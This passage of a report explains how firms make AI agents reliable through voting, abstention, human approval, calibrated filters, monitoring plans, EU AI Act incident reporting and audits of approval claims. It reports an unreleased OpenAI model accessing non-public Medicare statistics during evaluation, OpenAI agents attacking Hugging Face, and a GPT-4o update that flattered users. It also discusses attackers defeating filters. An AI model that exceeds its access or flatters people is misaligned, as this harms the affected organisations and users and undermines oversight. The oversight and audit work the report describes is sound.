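Some providers poll several models and take the majority answer. This works well if each model is right more often than not and their errors are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The reference answer to each question was the majority choice of 100 human annotators. On the main set, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On the other two sets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

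Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions in the main set, although independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. People often disagree about such questions, and some of these models are old, but the newer judges that Hossain and colleagues tested had more strongly correlated errors.

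Majority voting also produces errors on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not show which one. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

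Another method samples one model several times and looks for disagreement among its answers. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. If the assistant names three different lawyers in five attempts, software can hold the email. But if the client's folder contains an old letter from a lawyer who no longer acts for her, the assistant may name that lawyer all five times, and the software would find no disagreement.

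### Abstaining when unsure

A system can also decline to act when it is unsure. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes KnowNo, a robot planner in which a language model scores several possible next actions. If only one action scores above a threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the user to choose. An assistant built this way would send the lease if only one lawyer fitted the request, and ask the employee which one they meant if two did.

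Abstention can remove many errors if the confidence scores are good. *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026) reports a simulation in which a system was wrong 45% of the time when it answered everything, but less than 10% of the time when it answered only the 20% of cases it was most confident about. The simulated scores matched the true chances of being right, which real models' scores often do not.

Ray's results for Gemma are a better guide to the burden with a real model. If the firm had turned each blocked request into a question for an employee, questions about 78% of the ordinary requests would have gone to employees, too many for the assistant to save much work.

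### Human approval

A person reviews the held emails, and that person's mistakes become part of the system's error rate. People tend to accept an automated adviser's suggestions even when they are wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) measured this effect in 27 radiologists, who classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

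The study used difficult images and predates today's models, so its percentages don't apply to a clerk reading emails. But the clerk also has reason to stop looking closely, because 98 of the 134 alerts each month are false. If she wrongly releases one in ten of the 36 real ones, another 3.6 bad emails go out and the total rises from 4 to 7.6. If the firm drops the filter and makes her approve everything, she must read 2,000 emails to find 40 bad ones, which takes about 67 hours a month at two minutes each.

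Amer and colleagues say that an approval step provides oversight only if the person approving has enough information, time and authority to refuse. The clerk therefore needs to see the attachment and the client's instructions beside the draft, and to have a workload that leaves time to read them.

The firm can estimate the reviewer's miss rate by occasionally adding a draft with a known fault to her queue and blocking that draft from leaving the firm. If she approves three of 20 such drafts, her estimated miss rate is 15%, although a sample that small leaves a wide margin of error. The firm should tell staff that it runs these tests.

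### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal calibration sets the filter's threshold so that its average miss rate stays at or below a target. The firm collects emails that people have confirmed as violations, scores them with the filter, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. In Ray's version, with n violations and a target miss rate m, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1) × m, rounded down. The filter blocks every email that scores at or above the threshold.

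With 99 violations and a target of 1%, the position is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the threshold is the lowest of the 99 scores. The next violation gets through only if it scores lower than all of them. If it is the same kind of violation as the others, any of the 100 is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance of a miss is at most 1 in 100. With fewer than 99 violations, the position rounds down to zero, and the filter has to block every email to keep its guarantee. A target of 5% needs at least 19 violations. Each half of Ray's data contained only 17 or 18, so the same thing happened to all 23 of his judges at that target.

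At a 2% error rate, the firm would have to check about 5,000 emails to find 99 violations, which is two and a half months of correspondence and about 165 hours of reading. The firm tolerates one bad email per 1,000, which requires only a 5% miss rate, so it could start with 19 violations, or about 950 emails.

The guarantee applies to the average over many possible sets of calibration emails, but the firm has only one set. With 99 violations and a 1% target, there is roughly one chance in seven that the threshold misses more than 2% of violations. Calibrating on more violations would narrow the range of likely miss rates. The method also does not limit false alarms, so a poor filter can meet its target by holding nearly every email.

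The guarantee no longer holds when new violations stop resembling the old ones. A new model version may make different mistakes, or a new client may send contracts of a kind the filter has never scored. The guarantee also fails when someone chooses inputs to deceive the filter. Ray shows that the firm can restore it by subtracting from its target miss rate the most that an attacker's rewriting can add, if someone has verified that maximum. This doesn't work when the target is 5% and rewriting can add 20 points or more, because the result would be below zero.

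### The dispute over wrapping

Engineers have built reliable systems from unreliable parts since at least the 1950s, when John von Neumann showed how. Samani and Atkeson argue that the same methods suit language models. Their main example is a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange blocks. Of its 100 first plans, 40 were valid. When a separate program checked each plan against the rules of the task and returned the errors to GPT-4 for revision, 88 of the 100 final plans were valid, and the program could reject the other 12.

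When GPT-4 checked the plans itself, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid ones. The model is long out of date, but the comparison still shows how much depends on the checker. The program had the exact rules of the task, while GPT-4 had only its own judgement.

Other evidence for wrapping is weaker. In Aksu's simulation, two checks raise a solver's reliability from 55% to 98%, but the simulation assumes that the checks make independent errors. When Aksu simulated solvers that were each right 60% of the time and had an error correlation of 0.2, majority voting levelled off at about 71% however many solvers took part. Raj (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision*, reports that a small model inside a wrapper scored 4.08 out of 5, while a larger model without one scored 1.23. The ten raters scored qualities such as process integrity and consistency, which Raj chose to reflect the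 wrapper's features, so the bare model was unlikely to score well.

Critics reply that software checks miss errors of meaning. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) argues that wrappers work when the possible answers are few or a program can search them all, but that otherwise they only filter or supplement what the model has already produced. *When the Code Autopilot Breaks* (2025) describes a model-written program that would pass a compilation check but left out the logic it was supposed to run.

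Developers of wrappers acknowledge some of these errors. *COVENANT* (2026) turns written instructions into a workflow that software enforces. It guarantees that the steps follow the workflow, but not that their results are right, and its model-based checker can accept wrong results and reject correct ones. Across 3,000 paired runs, there were 1,081 recoveries, 184 regressions, and 623 cases that failed either way. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) found that watching for error messages was not enough when tools returned plausible but wrong results. Adding a check on meaning caught every such fault, but this was a controlled test in which the researchers had planted the faults.

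The engineers are right about structural rules, and about semantic rules for which the checker has its own source of truth, such as the delivery records in three-way matching. They are also right about some rules without such a source, if the firm has measured the error rate of the whole system, can accept that rate, and faces nobody trying to cause errors. Rules for routine emails to familiar clients may meet these conditions.

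A checker that is itself a model reading the same text cannot guarantee a rule that must never be broken, such as "Never reveal the client's lowest price to the other side." Testing cannot show that the checker will never miss a disclosure, and the other side's lawyer has a reason to write letters that draw the figure out.

Wrappers can still limit the damage from an error they cannot detect. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) describes a wrapper for a model that writes code for scientific experiments. The model's code may test the wrong idea, but it cannot read the data reserved for the final test or replace the statistical test with a weaker one. Similarly, the firm can keep the client's lowest price in a folder that the assistant cannot open.

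### Writing a semantic rule as a tolerated rate

Amer and colleagues recommend writing a rule about meaning on the assumption that its enforcement will sometimes fail. The rule should set an acceptable error rate for a particular kind of use and a particular adversary, and name the people who will look into mistakes. The one-page scope for the assistant contains the line "Nothing confidential that the recipient has no right to see", with no rate attached. A version that a reviewer could test might read as follows, with invented figures:

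- **Violation:** an external email that contains information from a client's folder which neither the client's written instructions nor the matter plan allows the recipient to have. Two lawyers decide separately, and a third settles disagreements.
- **Tolerated rate:** at most 1 in 1,000 emails sent, after all filters and approvals.
- **Use:** emails in English on open property matters, with the approved versions of the assistant and its filters.
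- **False alarms:** the filters hold at most 10% of good emails, and a person decides on each held email within two working hours.
- **Adversary:** an outsider who can place any document in a client's folder and knows which filter the firm uses, but cannot see its scores. Testers with the same powers make 300 attempts, and none may succeed.
- **Excluded material:** settlement limits and medical records stay in folders that the assistant cannot open.
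- **Expiry:** the rate lapses when the model, a filter or the type of matter changes, until the firm has tested the system again.

The tolerated rate applies to emails that leave the firm, so the accuracy of one filter is not enough to show that the provider meets it. Showing this before approval takes about 3,000 checked emails with no violations, by the rule of three. The limit on false alarms prevents the provider from meeting the rate by blocking most of the firm's emails.

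The adversary needs a separate line because an average over ordinary emails is a poor guide to how often someone looking for exceptions will succeed. Suppose the filters let through only 1 ordinary email in 10,000 that should have been held, but an attacker who tries twice a month succeeds half the time. The attacker then causes about one disclosure a month, whatever the average for ordinary emails. Even 300 failed attempts show only that those testers did not get through with those methods. The line on excluded material therefore protects the information whose loss the firm could not bear, and a reviewer can check it by logging in as the assistant and trying to open the folder.

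## Monitoring the system in use and reporting incidents

The firm's tolerance of one bad email in 1,000 ends when the model, a filter or the type of matter changes, but only if someone notices the change. If the provider replaces the assistant's model without telling anyone, staff will see the same screen and assume the old approval still holds.

Monitoring, unlike an action gate, reveals a fault only after the system has acted on it, perhaps many times. Its value depends on how soon someone notices the fault and what they do next.

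### What a monitoring plan fixes in advance

For each thing the firm monitors, the plan should state what to measure, how often and by whom, which result triggers action, and what the action is. The firm should set the trigger and the action before anything goes wrong, because a manager with a pile of unpaid invoices has an incentive to dismiss two misdirected leases as isolated mistakes.

A plan for the assistant might look like this, with invented figures:

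| What to watch | Who checks, and how often | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in emails | A lawyer who did not request them reads 100 random emails and 50 high-risk ones a month | One wrong email | Find the cause within two working days |
| | | Two wrong emails in the random sample | Assistant drafts only; staff send |
| Complaints | Duty manager, daily | Any report of a wrong recipient or attachment | Trace the email that day and search for similar ones |
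| Payments | Accounts clerk matches the log with the bank's records, daily | Any mismatch | Stop payments until someone explains it |
| Inputs and users | Software counts, weekly | An email in a language the tests did not cover | Staff handle those emails |
| | | Filter holds under 4% or over 10% of emails | Test the filter the same day |
| Model and tools | Software compares versions daily and runs 200 past tasks weekly | Any unapproved version, or ten errors in the 200 tasks | Return to the approved version, or drafts only |
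| Use outside scope | Risk officer reads 50 staff requests a month | Any task outside the stated purpose | Block the task and check whether it creates new legal duties |

Most of these actions restrict the assistant without switching it off. A plan that only allows a complete stop is less likely to be followed, because the person in charge will hesitate to halt 2,500 emails and payments a month over one mistake.

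### What EU law requires of providers and deployers

Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider of a high-risk AI system must run a documented monitoring system throughout the AI system's lifetime. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data, and use it to check that the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the AI system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so an authority can ask to see it.

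Article 72 sets no sample size, frequency or trigger for monitoring. The original Act required the Commission to impose a template for the monitoring plan. The 2026 amendment replaced this requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, which the European Union said would give providers more flexibility. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

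The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, tell the provider what they find. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authority. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of financial services law.

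A provider can count failed tool calls across all its customers, but it cannot tell that a lease went to the wrong lawyer, because only the firm knows who should have received it. The contract should therefore specify which errors the firm reports to the provider, how soon it reports them, and which client details it removes first.

The start date of the provider's duty is unclear. The amendment postponed the high-risk classification rules and the duties in Article 26, but not Article 72 or the reporting duty in Article 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* concludes that both articles have applied since 2 August 2026 to AI in products such as medical devices. But an authority would struggle to enforce them until the high-risk classification rules apply. A provider that sells such products would be sensible to prepare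 its reporting procedure now.

### Error rates

Reading 100 randomly chosen emails a month is a poor way to find a rare fault. If the fault affects one email in 1,000, the chance that the sample contains at least one case is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. Over a year the chance rises to about 70%. To have a 95% chance of finding the fault within a month, the firm would have to read about 1,550 of that month's 2,000 emails, which takes 52 hours at two minutes each. If the reader notices only half of the wrong emails, the monthly chance of finding the fault in a sample of 100 is about 5%.

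Random samples are much better at detecting large failures than small ones. If the filters stop working and 2% of emails go out wrong, a random sample of 100 will include at least one bad email 87% of the time. A random sample also gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate, which none of the other methods can provide.

The triggers in the plan follow from the same arithmetic. If the true rate is the tolerated one in 1,000, about one monthly sample a year will contain a bad email, so a single error justifies an investigation but not a suspension. At that rate, fewer than 1% of samples would contain two, so finding two is good reason to think the rate has risen.

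With a targeted sample, the reader checks the emails where mistakes are likely. Suppose that 200 of the month's emails go to someone the assistant has never written to before, and that one of the two bad emails is among them. A reader who checks 50 of the 200 has a 25% chance of finding it, for half the work of the random sample. The firm still needs the random sample because the targeted sample doesn't cover the other 1,800 emails.

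Any email can draw a complaint, and collecting complaints costs the firm almost nothing. If one bad email in four leads to a complaint, and two bad emails go out each month, the firm will hear about at least one of them in 44% of months. But people complain only about what they notice. A client will probably report a missing lease, while a lawyer who receives the other side's private notes may keep quiet. The firm should also send itself a test complaint now and then, because if nobody is reading the inbox, it could wrongly conclude that there were no mistakes.

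The firm can check every payment by matching the log with the bank's records. Monthly statements from suppliers also show what the firm owed, which the bank's records do not. If the assistant paid the cleaner instead of the electrician, the bank's records and the log will agree, but the electrician's statement will show an unpaid invoice. No comparable outside record shows whether an email contains confidential information, so someone has to read the text.

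### Changes in inputs and users

The assistant can become less reliable even if it doesn't change. If the provider tested it only in English and German and the firm takes on a French client, the risk rises with the first French email, long before a sample of 100 is likely to contain an error. Software can give early warning of such changes with little work by counting languages, new recipients and new staff in the log, which doesn't require interpreting the text.

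According to VDE, the draft European standard on logging similarly distinguishes changes in internal factors, such as performance or data, from changes in external ones, such as users or the environment.

The share of emails the filter holds is another signal to monitor. In the earlier example, the filter held 134 of 2,000 emails a month, or 6.7%. If that share falls to 2%, the assistant may have improved, or the filter may have stopped reading attachments. Staff are unlikely to complain about fewer interruptions, so the plan needs a lower limit on the share as well as an upper one.

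### Silent changes to the model and its tools

The assistant's software can log the model version only under the name that the provider supplies. Some names always point to the provider's latest model, so the log entry can stay the same while the model changes. The provider can also rewrite the standing instructions or adjust a filter without changing the model. The contract should fix the version, require notice of any change, and specify how long the old version will remain available. The same terms fit naturally in the written agreement that Article 25 requires between the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier.

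The firm can check for undisclosed changes by giving the assistant the same 200 past tasks every week, in a test account that blocks outgoing email. It should compare the number of errors rather than the wording, since a model can phrase the same answer differently each time. At a 2% error rate, the firm would expect about four errors, so it could set an alarm at ten or more. If results are independent, an unchanged model would trigger the alarm in fewer than 1% of weeks, and a model whose error rate has tripled to 6% would trigger it in about three weeks out of four. A rise from 2% to 3% would trigger it less than one week in ten, so the test is better suited to detecting abrupt changes than slow decline.

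A fixed test also detects only the kinds of fault it covers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, within days of its release, after users complained that it flattered them. A weekly check of recipients and attachments would have missed this fault.

### Use outside the scope

The gate already counts attempts to break the structural lines of the scope. The risk officer in the plan reads a sample of requests to find tasks that break only the purpose line, such as ranking job applicants. By reading 50 requests a month, the officer will usually miss occasional misuse but will probably notice misuse that becomes a habit across a department.

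The firm should tell staff that someone reads their requests and why. When staff use the system outside its scope, the firm should also ask what they were trying to do, since repeated use of this kind may mean that the scope is too narrow for the work.

*Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, proposes a wider set of categories. RadarFirst's *Why AI Incident Management Must Evolve* lists them as functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The plan above does little to monitor human factors, so the firm could also measure the share of planted errors that its approving clerk catches. One firm cannot measure large-scale impacts.

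### What a power to stop needs

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For an assistant that pays a partner's invoices and sends about 12 emails an hour, this means that the duty manager can suspend it without first asking the partner, and that someone with the same authority is available whenever it is working. If it takes four hours to find the right person, the assistant sends another 48 emails in that time.

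The firm should be able to stop the assistant without relying on the model to obey an instruction. It can do this by removing the assistant's logins at the mail gateway and the bank. The firm should rehearse this and measure the time between the manager's order and the assistant's last action, including any payments already queued.

Managers will be reluctant to suspend the assistant if its work then stops too. Writing 95 emails a day at five minutes each takes about eight hours, so each day of suspension needs a full day of someone's time, plus time for the payments. If the firm has cut the job of the person who used to do this work, it no longer has a fallback. Running without the assistant for half a day each quarter would expose that problem before an emergency. Returning to the previous model version fixes some faults faster, but it also needs a rehearsal because the old version may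 not work with tools that the provider has since changed.

Stopping the assistant or restoring an old version does not undo what it has already done. A bank can try to recall a transfer, but once the money has arrived, the bank usually needs the payee's consent. An email sent outside the firm is practically impossible to recall. If the gateway holds each email for ten minutes and the bank releases payments at five o'clock, the manager can cancel recent actions before they take effect. For actions that have already taken effect, the plan should specify who asks the recipient to delete the document, who tells the client, and how staff find every other action by the faulty version. Staff can find those actions only if the log records the version behind each one.

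### Reporting a serious incident

The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. For systems that the AI Office supervises, the provider reports to the Office instead. A serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, according to Springlex (2024), a copy of the Act.

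The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. The final deadline depends on the harm. Makers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk", have similar deadlines under a voluntary code of practice. The right-hand column follows the summary in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

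| Event | High-risk system | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of laws protecting individuals | 2 days | No separate class |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate class | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |
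| Later reports | A complete report must follow an incomplete one; no fixed date | Every four weeks, and a final one within 60 days of resolution |

EU medical device law also sets reporting deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days. To avoid double reporting, makers of AI medical devices use Article 73 of the AI Act to report only infringements of fundamental rights obligations, and report other incidents under medical device law.

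A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty. The 15-day reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, so a deployer that waits ten days to tell the provider may leave it only five days to report.

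After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Installing a fix immediately could destroy evidence, whereas revoking the system's login credentials stops the harm and leaves the model, instructions and logs unchanged.

It can be hard to say when a provider became aware of an incident. The date of a death is clear, but a hiring tool's pattern of rejecting older applicants may show up only in months of results. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the draft guidance counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents. Providers must report these only if they lead to one of the listed harms. The Act required this guidance by August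 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, the Commission released a draft for comment that September, along with a reporting form. It is unclear whether a final version exists.

Article 73 of the AI Act would not cover the firm's misdirected lease, because the assistant is not a high-risk system. But the lease contains personal data, so the GDPR normally requires the firm to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the mistake, unless the mistake is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A firm whose incident plan covers only the AI Act could miss this deadline.

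### The Medicare portal case

On 18 June 2026, during an evaluation, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics in a data portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI said the model had not accessed personal health records. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and called the company's response "not good enough".

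OpenAI did not learn of the access for between six and eleven weeks, and it then took at least another ten days to tell anyone in the government. Reporting deadlines address only the second delay, because they run from the day the company becomes aware. OpenAI found the access while reviewing training incidents, after its agents' attack on the technology company Hugging Face had become public. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. The affected agency's own monitoring therefore could not be relied on to reveal the breach if OpenAI had not reported it.

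Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report in such cases. He told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to inform people even with partial information, and to use the right channels so that several parts of a government know. Sending the first notice to a public address risked the right people not reading it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later described emails and texts showing delays in Canberra too. A monitoring plan should name a contact at each organisation that the system could affect, and someone should check that the contact answers.

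Article 73 would probably not have required a report if the same thing had happened in Europe. The model was unreleased and under evaluation, so it was not a high-risk system on the market, and access to statistics does not easily fit any of the four kinds of harm. The five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the case more closely, though it is debatable whether this breach was serious. OpenAI would have exceeded that limit even if it learned of the access on the last day of August. In October, Australia was considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome.

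### How well firms monitor

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many faults firms miss in the AI systems they use. The evidence is mostly people's descriptions of their difficulties, which explain why monitoring might be poor but not how poor it is. NIST held three workshops with practitioners in 2025 and reviewed the literature for the report by Rao and colleagues, which quotes repeated calls for guidance on monitoring methods. A summary by the consultancy iason lists trouble with detecting gradual changes in a model, collecting reliable reference answers to compare with its outputs, and combining logs from several systems. It also mentions cost, shortages of expertise and misaligned incentives. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring Deployed AI Systems* adds gaps in standards and data sharing.

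IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* is a more direct account, by a practitioner who helps deployers of high-risk systems prepare for the Act. The practitioner repeatedly finds the same gaps in their evidence, including a belief that monitoring "is the vendor's job". The account gives no counts, and firms that hire such help may differ from those that don't. Still, the belief is understandable, since the provider also has a duty to monitor.

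Searching for incidents after the fact can be expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents, using its own models and around 7,000 dedicated processors. The company had notified more than 100 organisations of cybersecurity incidents involving its agents.

A reviewer can also ask for the firm's history of faults, which is better evidence than any of this. For each fault in the past year, the firm should be able to give the date it began, the date someone noticed it, how they noticed, and the date someone acted. If the firm learned of every fault from a client's complaint, the samples and weekly tests are not finding anything, and the reviewer should ask who has been doing them.

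## Carrying out an audit of one claim

A firm compiles its own fault history, so a reviewer may also want an auditor to check the firm's claims about its AI system. Zhao and colleagues show how an auditor could check one common claim, "a person approves every external email".

### Accepting the work

Accountants already have a method for checking statements other than financial accounts, set out in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Sustainability reports now have a separate standard, but ISAE 3000 still applies to other subjects, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025). In Germany, auditors who use IDW PS 861, the national standard for AI systems, base their reports on ISAE 3000, as Rödl & Partner's *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861* explains.

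Before accepting the work, the auditor must decide whether the criteria, the benchmarks for judging the subject, are suitable and whether the evidence can be obtained. Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors using them would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this reliability test, because one auditor might count wrong payments while another looked for leaked documents.

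If the client cannot correct such a problem, the auditor must decline the work unless a law requires it. The auditor must also decline if the client's restrictions would make a conclusion impossible. For example, a firm might offer its agent's own log but withhold the mail gateway's. The auditor would know in advance that they could not use the agent's log alone to rule out emails missing from it.

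*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, gives evidence of how a company governs its AI systems, whereas an ISAE 3000 engagement can examine what one system did. Compact's *AI assurance strategies for black box models* adds that ISO 42006, which sets requirements for auditing those management systems, does not cover individual AI systems either.

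### Rewriting the claim

Zhao and colleagues adapt these preconditions in their definition of an auditable claim, with its named rule, scope, records, writers and decision rule. They add that the records must be obtainable. "A person approves every external email" names no policy version, period, record or writer, so they rewrite it:

| Element | Entry for the March claim |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: each email with an attachment sent outside the firm must fall within a grant that names its recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. |
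| Actions and period | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent to external addresses from 1 to 31 March 2026 |
| Records and writers | The agent's log, written by the agent; the grant log, written by the authorization server; the delivery log, written by the mail gateway |
| Decision rule | The three verdicts below, with the gateway's log as evidence that no email is missing |

The new claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments. If the agent typed a client's lowest price into the body of an email, the auditor would not count it. ISAE 3000 allows an audit of part of a subject, but the auditor may have to state in the report that the audit does not cover the rest. A buyer who worries about the text of emails needs a second claim that covers it.

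### Fixing the decision rule

Under the rule that Zhao and colleagues propose, the auditor can reach three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the required records establish that the agent took an action within the scope that violated the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing grant, the record that should hold the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action within the scope, and each action complied.
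- **Undecidable:** neither of these holds, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

The auditor and the firm should agree on the rule before anyone reads the records. Otherwise, a firm that learns of an unapproved email could say the policy was meant only for contracts. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor cannot accept a change in terms without reasonable justification, and even then cannot disregard evidence obtained before the change.

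### Collecting and matching the records

In the March case, the identity team exports the grant log and the IT department exports the delivery log, so neither passes through the team that runs the agent. ISAE 3000 also requires the auditor to request a written statement that the firm has provided all the relevant information it knows of. Because this statement comes from the firm itself, the auditor has to compare it with the other evidence.

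The auditor then matches the agent's log with the gateway's in both directions, as the firm does for payments. One check is whether the agent's log contains every delivery, which financial auditors call a test of completeness. The other is whether the logged emails went out, which they call a test of occurrence. When two sources disagree, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to work out what further checks would resolve the conflict.

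A matching program that finds no discrepancies may be too lenient. Dai and colleagues checked for this by comparing 199 clean records with ledgers from the wrong runs, and their program flagged all 199. An auditor could match the agent's March log against April's deliveries, which should produce a mismatch for almost every entry.

### Five states of the evidence

Zhao and colleagues examine the March claim using five sets of evidence. Some bear on the whole claim and others on a single email.

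In the first state, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which contains no record of any email, so the March claim is undecidable.

In the second state, three records match for one email. The authorization server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user had approved a grant for a specific recipient and attachment. The agent's log refers to that grant, and the gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15 with the same recipient and attachment hash. This email complied with P-7. To support the claim for the whole month, the auditor would still have to match the records for every other delivery.

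The third state concerns an email that the agent sent to a press address on 6 March. A user had confirmed it in the agent's chat window, and the gateway recorded the delivery, but the authorization server has no grant for it. If the server's log is complete for the period in which someone could have issued a grant, the email violated P-7 and contradicts the March claim. The user may well have wanted to send the email, but P-7 requires a grant from the server, and a click in the chat window does not create one.

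In the fourth state, the agent's log records no grant for an email and lacks the identifier that would link it to other records. The firm also lost the server's log for that hour while moving its storage. The verdict on this email is undecidable, because a grant may have existed. The auditor should not report a violation, but should report the lost log as a separate record-keeping fault.

In the fifth state, the signed, hash-chained log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route its software does not log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The server has no grant for the fourth email either, but P-7 covers only what the agent sent, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. If the gateway had recorded which program sent it,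 the auditor could have counted a second violation or excluded the email from the claim.

The case is invented, and Zhao and colleagues did not test the method. They suggest a test in which researchers plant known violations in complete records, then delete fields or whole logs and measure how often auditors reach the right verdict. The researchers would also measure how often auditors wrongly report a violation and how long each check takes. Other proposals are at a similar stage. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine whole AI systems, found that over 66% were concepts or proposals.

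### Why support takes more evidence than contradiction

Suppose the agent sent 600 emails with attachments in March. If the grant log is complete and the auditor finds one email without a grant, the claim is false, even if the other 599 had grants. If the auditor matches 599 emails to grants but cannot determine whether the last one had a grant, the claim is undecidable. Matching all 600 supports the claim only if the gateway's log would have recorded any other emails with attachments.

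The claim is contradicted whether one email or 300 lacked approval, so the auditor should report the number of violations along with the verdict.

A firm that expects occasional mistakes can instead claim that at least 99% of these emails had a valid grant. The auditor could then check 300 of them drawn at random. If all 300 had a valid grant, the rule of three would support the claim with 95% confidence. The auditor has to draw the sample from the gateway's log, because a sample from the agent's log would miss any email the agent left out.

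Zhao and colleagues do not include sampling or materiality (whether an error is large enough to matter to the report's readers) in their method. Professional auditors use both. Under ISAE 3000, "reasonable assurance" means that the auditor has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. "Limited assurance" takes less work and leaves a higher risk.

### Testing a wrapper

Some claims are about a control, such as "our software blocks payments to unlisted accounts". A month without such a payment is weak evidence for this claim, because the model may never have attempted one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes how internal auditors evaluate both the design of a control and its operation. Similarly, for reasonable assurance, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to do more than ask staff whether a relevant control exists, and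 to test its operation if the conclusion relies on the control.

For the firm's payment gate, the auditor can start with the bank's list of the month's 500 payments and look for an earlier gate decision on each. A payment without one either bypassed the gate or had its record lost by the gate. The auditor should also try to reach the bank without going through the gate, as a reviewer would before approval.

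Next, the auditor uses a test account to submit known violations, each paired with a similar permitted case to show whether the gate blocks too much. The pairs might be payments of €501 and €500, or an approved account number with and without one changed digit. A few pairs per rule are enough if the auditor has also read the gate's code and confirmed that it makes the same comparison every time. If even one violation gets through, the auditor must treat it as a defect in the gate rather than an acceptable error rate.

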